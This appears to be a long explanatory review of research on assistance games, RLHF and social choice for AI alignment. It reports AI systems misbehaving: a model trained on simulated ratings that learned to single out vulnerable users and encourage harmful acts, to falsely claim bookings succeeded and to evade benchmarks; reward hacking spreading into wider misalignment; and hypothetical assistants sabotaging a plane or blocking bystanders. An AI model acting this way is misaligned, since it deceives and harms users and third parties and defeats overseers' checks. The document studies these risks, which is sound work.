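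The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each cycle, the model held conversations and was then trained to imitate those with especially good ratings and avoid those with especially bad ones.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
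|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful desire | Encouraging drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | Claiming that the booking had succeeded, or steering the user away from booking |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | Taking the step and enjoying it | Leaving out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorsing even extreme views |

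The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which Williams and colleagues consider unrealistic for the therapy setting. They therefore made only some users "gameable", so that harmful replies could win a good rating only from them. When just 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also found them when the descriptions gave no such hint.

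Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2 percent of users are gameable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reveal it either, since the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. The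 filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to reason in private before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to manipulate that user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so the researchers don't treat it as proof of intent.

This experiment comes closest to the case of an assistant that steers its principal towards an easy answer. It differs from the real case mainly in that the users were simulated and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The model exploited weaknesses that users already had and did not gradually change what anyone wanted. Runs of up to ten steps were too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse. The same pattern appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

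### The evidence since 2024

All three experiments used models that are small by present standards. Their critics do not dispute the basic incentive. Chandna and colleagues call it clearly true in theory, and write that production systems trained on user feedback have come to mislead people. They question how strong the incentive is when companies train on paid evaluators' judgements in a well-built system, where being right is often the easiest way to earn a good rating. The advantage of being right should shrink as tasks become harder to check, but the corrected experiment used stories that a judge could read in full.

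Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to exploit the reward in the company's own production training environments became misaligned more broadly. They also released code and models from their own work. Misalignment was rare in that work and the error bars were fairly wide, so they could conclude little about inoculation prompting, a remedy in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable. These findings matter for RLHF because a model that learns to fool its raters might also become misaligned in other ways. But they concern flawed rewards in general and do not depend on the overseer knowing less than the machine.

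### An assistant trained by solving the game

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to solve an assistance game in which a human builds a house in a version of Minecraft and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier attempts had involved about ten possible goals or fewer. Both players gain one point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose one for each incorrect one.

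PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to train an assistant to help build houses. The assistant started out knowing nothing about the house, so most of its early placements were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. Even when the researchers rewarded it only for its own actions and added a term to the training objective that encouraged correct placements, it completed only about 7 percent of each house.

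AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Training works as follows:

1. A simulated human builds a house from a collection. The assistant sees the grid and both players' past actions.
2. A neural network turns this history into four outputs: promising moves, the reward still to come, the probable type of block at each position in the finished house, and the human's next action.
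3. The search tries out sequences of moves, using the network's predictions of what the human will do.
4. After play, training adjusts the network towards the moves that the search preferred, the rewards that followed, the true house and the human's real actions.

The search cannot look up the reward, because it depends on the hidden house θ. It uses an average over the assistant's current beliefs:

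R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | history).

A block that is 70 percent likely to be right has an immediate expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that is 40 percent likely to be right has a value of −0.2. So the assistant has a reason to wait and watch when it is unsure, even though waiting itself earns no reward.

The assistant also needed a model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models. Those that assumed a nearly optimal builder predicted real actions badly, built much faster than people do and produced the worst assistants. Models based only on imitation predicted well, but their small errors accumulated, so the simulated builders fell behind real ones. Models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants. These results are consistent with the earlier ones on misspecification, although here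 a poor human model made the assistant less useful, not dangerous.

They then compared the finished assistant with two others whose training followed the early stages of how companies train language models. The first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions. The second received further training to imitate an expert human helper. Each worked with the same simulated human.

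| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison does not include full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and nobody could sensibly judge whether a step left was better than a step up. The imitator also learned from only nine recorded sessions with the expert, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation against the true plans. The table is therefore good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it beats the usual method.

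Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order and after a practice round. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that, after someone corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones itself.

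The experiment avoids most of the situations that make assistance games fail. The assistant helped less than a human expert did, and it had no private information, since the builder saw the whole grid as well as the plan. The plan was fixed, so the assistant could not gain by persuading anyone to want a simpler house. Each game had one human, who could not switch the assistant off. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right.

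Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games to train language models. Chat messages would be the moves, and written task descriptions would serve as the hidden goal θ. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the task was done. The assistant would then earn nothing for fooling the simulated human if the judge noticed. But the assistant might learn to fool the judge too, and in experiments by Williams and colleagues such judges often missed subtle steering. A version for programming seems more robust, because the hidden goal would be a set of tests and the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user had overlooked.

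### A guarantee when both sides learn

There is no proof that AssistanceZero will perform well. The July 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proves a performance guarantee for a simpler game of many short rounds. As described earlier, the guarantee is 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

The 63 percent limit comes from treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists a response to each signal the human can give. The human picks the response that suits her current preference, and each extra response helps less when the menu already covers most preferences. Filling the menu is then at least as hard as the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible, and the limit carries over from that problem.

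The two players also have to find the same menu without a common planner. In the solution, the human computes what a single planner controlling both players would do, and rarely changes strategy. The assistant keeps a separate record for each signal, learns which response earns the most reward, and adapts when the human changes strategy. It needs neither a model of the human nor the information that it is playing an assistance game.

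Over T rounds, the shortfall from the 63 percent mark grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, or to T^(1/2) if the players agree on a code beforehand. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks to nothing, but possibly slowly. With ten actions each, and taking the unstated constants as 1 but keeping the logarithms, the first bound tells one nothing until more than 100 trillion rounds have passed, and the second until several billion have. (This is a rough calculation from the published formulas. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.)

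The theorem's conditions matter more than the speed. The human has to follow a demanding algorithm, which real people will not do. Each round is separate, so the assistant's actions have no lasting effects, and the assistant has no private information. Most importantly, it sees the true reward after every round. RLHF fails in the experiments because the assistant gets only a person's opinion of the result. If an assistant applied the same learning rule to ratings, the theorem would be about ratings instead of the true reward, and it could hold even if the assistant had learned to get good ratings by deceiving people.

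### Whether the learned program reasons like an assistant

Some alignment researchers who admire the framework do not work on it because they expect highly capable AI to come from scaled-up deep learning. Deep learning searches through possible programs for one that scores well on the training signal. The intelligence is in the resulting program, so that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But training constrains only the program's behaviour on the training inputs. Many programs behave alike on those inputs, and only some of them reason as an assistant should. An assistance game describes the desired program but provides no way to ensure that training finds it.

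AssistanceZero, a deep learning system with a built-in place for beliefs about the goal, partly addresses this. Its search uses a human-written formula to act on those beliefs. This is close to the combination of deep learning and more programmable methods that Russell hoped for in the exchange with Yudkowsky. Designers can read the predicted house from the network and check how often the prediction is right. The assistant also uses the history of play. It built about 25 percent of the house with memory and none of it without.

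However, Laidlaw and colleagues also had the trained network pick moves directly, without the search. It built 27.3 percent of the house, compared with 27.0 percent with the search. They report this to show that AssistanceZero does not beat PPO merely by using more computation during play. The result also means that the network had learned the skill itself, and nothing in the design forces its direct choice of moves to depend on its prediction of the house. Even with the search on, the assistant's beliefs come from training, so if the network gives almost no probability to what the user wants, the search will pursue the wrong thing, as Carey's assistant did with its faulty sign.

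A program that considers which goals the user might have and a program that has learned many suitable responses could behave identically on houses like those in the training data. It would be easier to tell them apart if the user wanted a bridge or changed the plan halfway through, but the published tests include neither case.

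## One assistant serving people who disagree

AssistanceZero built each house for one person, and the formal games so far have also had a single principal. But a recommendation system or a household robot affects several people, who may want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the assistance game to this case. A second paper with the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) reworked the results a few months later.

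In their version, N people have private reward functions R₁ to R_N. Each gives the assistant a demonstration, and the assistant then chooses a course of action τ that maximises

W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ)),

where W is a welfare function, such as the sum. Each person, however, cares only about their own R. The players no longer share a payoff, so a person may gain by misleading the assistant about what they want.

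Suppose Harriet shares a flat with Tom. She wants it at 18 degrees and he wants 22. Each sets the dial for one day, and the assistant then holds the average for the rest of the winter. If both are honest, they get 20. But if Tom sets the dial to 26, the average is 22, exactly what he wants. Harriet can reply with 10, which brings the average back to 18. If the dial runs from 5 to 30, they end up with Tom at 30 and Harriet at 6. The average is then 18, and Harriet wins only because the dial gives her more room to exaggerate. (This example is an illustration and not a published result.)

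Harriet also departed from her natural choice in the paperclip game, when she made one of each item to show that she valued them almost equally. Misleading the assistant in that game would have lowered her own payoff, whereas here it lowers Tom's.

### Gibbard's theorem

A rule for making group decisions is called straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that, if people may have any preferences at all, a rule with three or more possible outcomes is straightforward only if one person decides the outcome. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that involve chance.

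Fickinger and colleagues apply this to demonstrations by treating each one as a vote and the assistant's courses of action as the candidates. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves, a straightforward rule without chance must either limit the assistant to two courses of action or let one person choose. A straightforward rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries.

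Under one such rule, the assistant draws a name at random and obeys that person. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the assistant can miss a good compromise. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Whichever name the assistant draws, the total value is 0.6, although the middle option would give 0.8.

Economists often avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that people can have only certain kinds of preferences. If a third flatmate wanted 21 degrees, and the assistant chose the middle of the three requested temperatures instead of the average, Tom couldn't gain by exaggerating. This works because each flatmate has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Fickinger and colleagues point out that preferences about real tasks are rarely so simple. Payments are another standard solution, but their setting excludes those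 too.

### A demonstration designed to mislead

Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 6 grid, where each square had three features that people might value. Two simulated people each demonstrated a 40-step route. The assistant pooled the routes, inferred a single reward function and followed the best route under it. The second person's weights on the three features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, which the second also valued highly, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. The second person did better with an exaggerated route when the first cared only about the third feature, because the exaggeration changed the reward function the assistant learned.

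The exaggeration follows the same arithmetic as Tom's. The assistant uses a common method that treats people as Boltzmann-rational and matches its own average feature counts, meaning how much of each feature it expects to encounter, to the average of the demonstrations. If φ* is the feature count that person i would like the assistant to have, the ideal demonstration has a count of

N φ* − (the sum of everyone else's counts).

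For Tom this is 2 × 22 − 18 = 26. On the grid, there may be no route with exactly the right count, so the person looks for the closest one. Fickinger and colleagues showed that finding it is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Some voting rules may be safe in practice because working out how to cheat takes too long, but this method of learning lacks that protection.

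The calculation requires the cheat to know the assistant's method and everyone else's demonstrations. It also minimises the distance between feature counts, which the earlier paper describes as an effective proxy for what the person really wants from the assistant. A real user would have to guess more, but Tom can tell without an algorithm that he should turn the dial up.

### Making false demonstrations costly

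Fickinger and colleagues' answer is to collect demonstrations that have real consequences for the people who give them. Tom has to live through a day at 26 degrees. Let τᵢ be person i's demonstration and g the rule by which the assistant turns everyone's demonstrations into an action. The person then maximises

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))],

where τ₋ᵢ stands for the other people's demonstrations. Here β measures how much the demonstration matters to the person compared with what the assistant does later. (It is not the rationality parameter of the same name.)

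Suppose that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A false demonstration costs the person at least 1 in direct reward, which counts β times, and can gain them at most M from the assistant. If β is greater than M, lying never pays, whatever rule the assistant uses. (The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step. If the assistant takes several steps, the argument needs M to be the largest total it can earn.)

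If rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. With a best reward of 10 and a next best of 9.9, β has to exceed 100, because someone who is nearly indifferent between two demonstrations loses very little reward by lying.

A smaller β still helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. Call one voter's utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from best to worst. Suppose one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets u₂. If voting has no other consequences, she therefore lies whenever u₂ is above 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible sets of utilities.

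If each voter also receives the option she votes for, and β equals 1, honesty is worth u₁ + 1/3 and lying is worth 2u₂, so she lies only if 2u₂ > u₁ + 1/3. This holds for one ninth of utilities. For example, a voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in the first case but not here, where honesty gives her 0.83 and lying 0.8.

In the grid experiment, the second person became honest once β was above about 100, and total welfare rose significantly. People can also raise β by giving more demonstrations. Under the earlier paper's formula, if someone's best option is worth 0.6 and her next best is worth 0.5, she must give more than 60 demonstrations before a single action by the assistant to ensure that lying more than 10 percent of the time is worse for her than honesty.

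This limitation is serious because the remedy works best when people do most of the work themselves. One day of setting the dial matters little compared with ninety days of winter, and a more capable assistant will usually do more with each demonstration. The remedy also can't be used when people express their preferences through ratings or surveys, which have no direct consequences for them, or when nobody can demonstrate the task.

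Some people may enjoy giving a misleading demonstration. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where abuse has consequences. But people might also hide harmless preferences from their employers, so consequences encourage honesty only if they apply to misleading demonstrations alone.

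### Whose preferences count, and how much

Even honest demonstrations may not give the assistant enough information. In the example with three options, each person demonstrates their favourite, so the assistant never learns that both would accept the middle one. Fickinger and colleagues proved that in a simple game with one noiseless human, an assistant that watches and then commits to an option can avoid any loss, but with several humans its losses can grow in proportion to the length of the game.

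One proposal is to let people reveal their whole ranking by working with the assistant. Each person repeatedly picks an option, and the assistant carries it out only if that person has not picked it before. Since people prefer good things sooner, they work down from their favourite. An option scores 1 point for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. The assistant then chooses uniformly at random half the time, and otherwise with probabilities proportional to the scores. With m options, the best possible welfare is at most √(m log m) times what this method achieves, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is weak, but the method needs only rankings and gives people a reason to report them honestly.

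The designers still have to choose W. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility, while an egalitarian one depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. Both count only the people the designers have included.

Adding utilities also requires a common scale, and a person's choices do not provide one. Fickinger and colleagues make each person's utilities sum to 1 in their voting example, but this is a convention. Suppose Harriet's utilities for three options are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Tom's are (0, 0.5, 0.5). The first option has the highest total, 0.9. If the assistant instead rescales each person's utilities so that their favourite is worth 1, Harriet's become about (1, 0.11, 0) and Tom's become (0, 1, 1), so the second option has the highest total, about 1.11. The egalitarian rule also picks the second option, since it is the only one that gives both people more than zero utility.

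Assuming that everyone is Boltzmann-rational with the same β produces a common scale. But people who choose more consistently then appear to care more, although they may just be paying more attention.

### Principals with different beliefs

People can also disagree about facts. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that if people share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell proved in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that this fails when beliefs differ. The result also appears in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

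In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

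0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet. No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can give both of them 27.

A Pareto-optimal assistant instead chooses the action that maximises

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities of the assistant's observations under each person's initial beliefs. The assistant judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, updated on those observations, and gives more weight to whoever predicted them better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. After three such independent observations, all favouring Alice, the ratio is 729 to 1, and the assistant gives Bob's interests almost no weight.

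Whether this outcome is good depends on whether it should be judged by people's own expectations. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while cutting the cake in half would have produced 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain, but they cannot both be right. An assistant that knew more about cakes than they do could see this in advance, and the theorem would still require it to settle the bet.

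The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and agree on a policy before the assistant starts. It doesn't cover whether they would lie about their beliefs or try to regain control later. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has good reason to switch the robot off. Critch and Russell note that such agreements work only if people remain willing to honour them after losing. They hope that fairer terms will make rival nations more willing to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones.

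### Raters who want to steer a model

Companies that train language models with RLHF often pool ratings from many people. Even if everyone is honest, the resulting model can serve them badly on average, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer answer A by 1 unit, and 30 prefer answer B by 5. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, A wins about 51 percent of comparisons, although B is better by 80 units in total.

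*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained model. For RLHF the ratio is at least about β, where β is again the rationality parameter. When training must also keep the model close to its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially with β, or without limit. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the ratio to about β/2, the best any method can guarantee. The loss grows with β because people who almost always pick their favourite reveal little about how much they prefer it.

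That guarantee covers the average over all users, but *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups. Training separately for every combination of overlapping groups would protect the subgroups, but ten groups could require 1,024 separate learning problems, each with little data.

Raters may also be dishonest. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which answers have two features, which could be humour and accuracy. One rater cares only about humour and the other only about accuracy. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of humour and no accuracy. If both raters are honest, a method that maximises total utility chooses A, which is worth 1/2 to each. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy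 as much as she likes humour, the method chooses B, which raises her utility to 3/4 but lowers the total from 1 to 3/4.

The damage can be much greater. Suppose one rater gets a tiny benefit from B and all the others value A highly. If she claims to care enormously about a feature that only B has and that nobody actually values, the method chooses B and welfare falls almost to zero.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1 percent with 100 raters. The proof treats answers as candidates in an election and applies Gibbard's theorem. A method that obeys one rater may choose an answer worth nothing to anyone else, and a method that only ever considers two answers may be limited to two that everyone dislikes.

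They then propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under stronger assumptions:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' values.
3. Choose the policy that does best if the true values are the least favourable ones within the margins.

This method extends the three-flatmate solution to many features at once. If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons each rater makes, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. With k raters, the welfare lost by using the method is roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second, so doubling the number of raters means each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the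 same.

The method assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, which is false if funnier answers have to be less accurate. The proof also assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in the example with 70 mild preferences and 30 strong ones, where the median favours A however many people take part.

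Payments are another way to discourage lying. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study an electricity grid that asks households to shift their use of appliances. The grid operator estimates each household's costs from its choices between pairs of options, then sets payments so that each household does best when the estimated total cost is lowest. Lying can still bring a small gain because the estimates are imperfect, but that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The method suits markets where people can express their costs in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for training AI systems.

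### What honesty costs in practice

The worst-case results do not show how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose with real preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calculates this loss for a rule that picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. It uses choices recorded in four earlier studies to estimate what each person wanted, then compares the rule with one that maximises total welfare.

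| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who might receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The rule loses less when majorities are larger, because a randomly chosen person is then more likely to want what most others want. The measured losses are far smaller than in the worst case, where a minority cares intensely about something the majority mildly opposes. The figures don't show how much lying the rule would prevent, because nobody observed these participants trying to manipulate the result.

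Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each question by a vote in which extra support for an answer never hurts that answer. This is compatible with Gibbard's theorem because each question in their model has only two possible answers, and a person's welfare is the sum of the results. A chatbot chooses from an enormous number of possible replies, so it doesn't have this protection against manipulation.

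They found that a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as one that answers each question by copying a random rater. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, without noise, such training is strategyproof. This is compatible with the examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, which concern methods that estimate each rater's utilities and then maximise the total or the minimum. The result also requires the model to vary its answers in proportion to its raters' disagreement.

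*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes evidence that pooled feedback works like a Borda count when a model is trained to give the highest-scoring answer every time. A Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot, so a voter can help her favourite by ranking its closest rival last. The survey recommends rules that are harder to manipulate and feedback that reveals more about how people differ, though by Gibbard's theorem no acceptable rule can be completely immune to manipulation.

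Some people would lose out even if everyone were honest. In the data on language models, which covered 2,387 people, maximising total welfare, RLHF and choosing a participant at random each left some participants worse off than if the model had answered at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also tried maximising total welfare subject to a minimum for each person, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below that minimum. This protected everyone, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate without making others worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not prove that this rule is strategyproof, and it gives people a new reason to exaggerate, since anyone who appears badly harmed receives more weight.

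## An assistant that serves one person at another's expense

In a multi-principal assistance game, everyone whose preferences count can show the assistant what they want. Many of the people an assistant affects will never have that chance. A care robot works in a flat where other people live, and a booking program books seats that strangers also want. Either assistant could learn its principal's preferences perfectly and still leave other people worse off.

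### Loyal and impartial assistants

Russell first describes an assistant that considers only its owner's preferences. In his example, when Harriet discovers that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, her assistant has already solved the problem by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, the assistant will not do this, because she would not want it to, but if she doesn't, nothing in its objective counts against the delay.

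One proposed solution is strict liability, which would make Harriet legally responsible for whatever her assistant does. Russell replies that this only gives the assistant a reason to avoid detection. Liability also wouldn't deter the many unpleasant acts that are legal, such as pushing into queues, or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. People leave many loopholes alone because they have some moral sense or aren't clever enough to find them. A highly capable assistant would find far more, and legislators would have to keep closing them.

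Russell describes concern for others with a "caring factor". Suppose Alice's utility is her own well-being plus C times Bob's. An assistant loyal to Alice then maximises

w_A + C · w_B,

where w_A and w_B are the two people's well-being. If C is 0.2, the assistant will impose a loss of 4 on Bob whenever Alice gains more than 0.8. If C is zero, it will impose any loss on him for any gain to her, and if C is negative, it will look for ways to hurt him. An assistance game with one principal has the same property. Bob matters only as much as θ makes him matter, and learning θ more accurately does not change that.

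The obvious alternative is an assistant that gives everyone equal weight, but nobody would buy one. If Harriet came home hungry after a long day, it might tell her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leave. Since nobody would buy such a machine, nobody would build it, and it would help no one. Equal weights also give people a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel. In *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article in Science Focus, Russell describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", whose joys and miseries are so intense that a utilitarian would give it almost everything. People could pretend to be utility monsters even if none exist.

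Russell concludes that the assistant needs some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society might compensate her when the assistant helps others. The economist Robin Hanson objects in his Overcoming Bias review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that giving Harriet any extra weight could bring the bad behaviour back. Suppose pushing into a queue saves her 6 minutes and makes ten people wait an extra minute each. An impartial assistant would wait its turn, but one that counts her minutes double would push in, because it would weigh her saving as 12 minutes against the others' 10.

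Hanson isn't alarmed by this, because he expects most people to have their own assistants, which would watch for cheating and act together to discourage it. In that case, clever machine servants would cause no more trouble than clever human ones. But this would protect only people who have a capable assistant, and only against conduct that others can recognise as a violation. It also assumes that rival assistants could cooperate.

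### Helping without knowing the goal

The most detailed experiments on harm to third parties use an assistant that tries to increase its user's empowerment without trying to learn what anyone wants. Empowerment is roughly the influence that a person's actions have on what happens later. Researchers originally proposed it as a motive for artificial agents themselves. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) defines it as the greatest possible causal flow from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect.

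Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied the idea to assistance. For a person in state s who can take a sequence of actions A before reaching a final state S′, they write

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over ways of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions tells you about the final state. If actions have predictable effects, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can step to any of four squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over one step. If boxes block two of the squares, so that those moves leave her where she is, three outcomes remain and she has about 1.6 bits.

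Empowerment is attractive because the assistant can help without guessing the person's goal. Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the candidates did not include the true goal, success fell to 55 percent. The assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. The empowering assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps.

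Empowerment also has a theoretical link to reward. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure the influence people have through their actual behavior, rather than the most they could have. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, increasing this influence raises a lower bound on the reward a Boltzmann-rational person earns on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable, and it covers only the person being helped.

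### Defining harm to a bystander

That leaves out everyone else in the room. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, reported that increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. In a fuller study, the group calls this bystander disempowerment and defines it by comparison with a reference assistant. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's empowerment, totalled over time, when the assistant follows policy π. The loss is

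D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π),

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive.

The result therefore depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that leaves a blocked door blocked has harmed nobody compared with a machine that does nothing, but it has disempowered whoever is behind the door compared with one that would have opened it. In the experiments, a natural comparison is an assistant that does nothing or moves at random.

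The group also proved when harm must follow. They call an action a local trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment by at least some amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose the assistant takes such actions η more times than the reference assistant would, and everything else it does differently benefits the bystander by at most ε. Then

D_B ≥ ηδ − ε,

so the bystander loses overall whenever ηδ is greater than ε. If the assistant blocks a corridor four extra times, each costing the bystander half a bit, and its other actions give back at most 0.8 bits, the loss is at least 1.2 bits. (These numbers are illustrative.)

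The theorem is close to simple arithmetic. The size of the user's gain does not appear in the bound and matters only because it explains why the assistant would choose such actions. The theorem does not show how often an assistant will face these choices or how often it will make them, so the group used simulation to study those questions.

### The gridworld experiments

Disempower-Grid is a set of small grid environments with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander each earn 1 point for reaching their own goal, whatever happens to the other, so their interests don't conflict directly. Both follow fixed path-planning rules, while the assistant is trained by reinforcement learning in 50-step episodes. In the main examples, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the grid has a narrow hallway that only one of them can pass through at a time.

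The group varied what the assistant could do:

| The assistant's abilities | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walks around, pushes and pulls neighbouring boxes | It pushed a box into the bystander's way out of the hallway and never pulled it back |
| Walks around, but can only push | It helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much |
| Moves any box without being on the grid | The bystander still lost influence, although the assistant could not stand in anyone's way |
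| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more often as training went on |

They trained assistants with four objectives that required no knowledge of anyone's goal. The harm was statistically significant under all four objectives in each of these grids.

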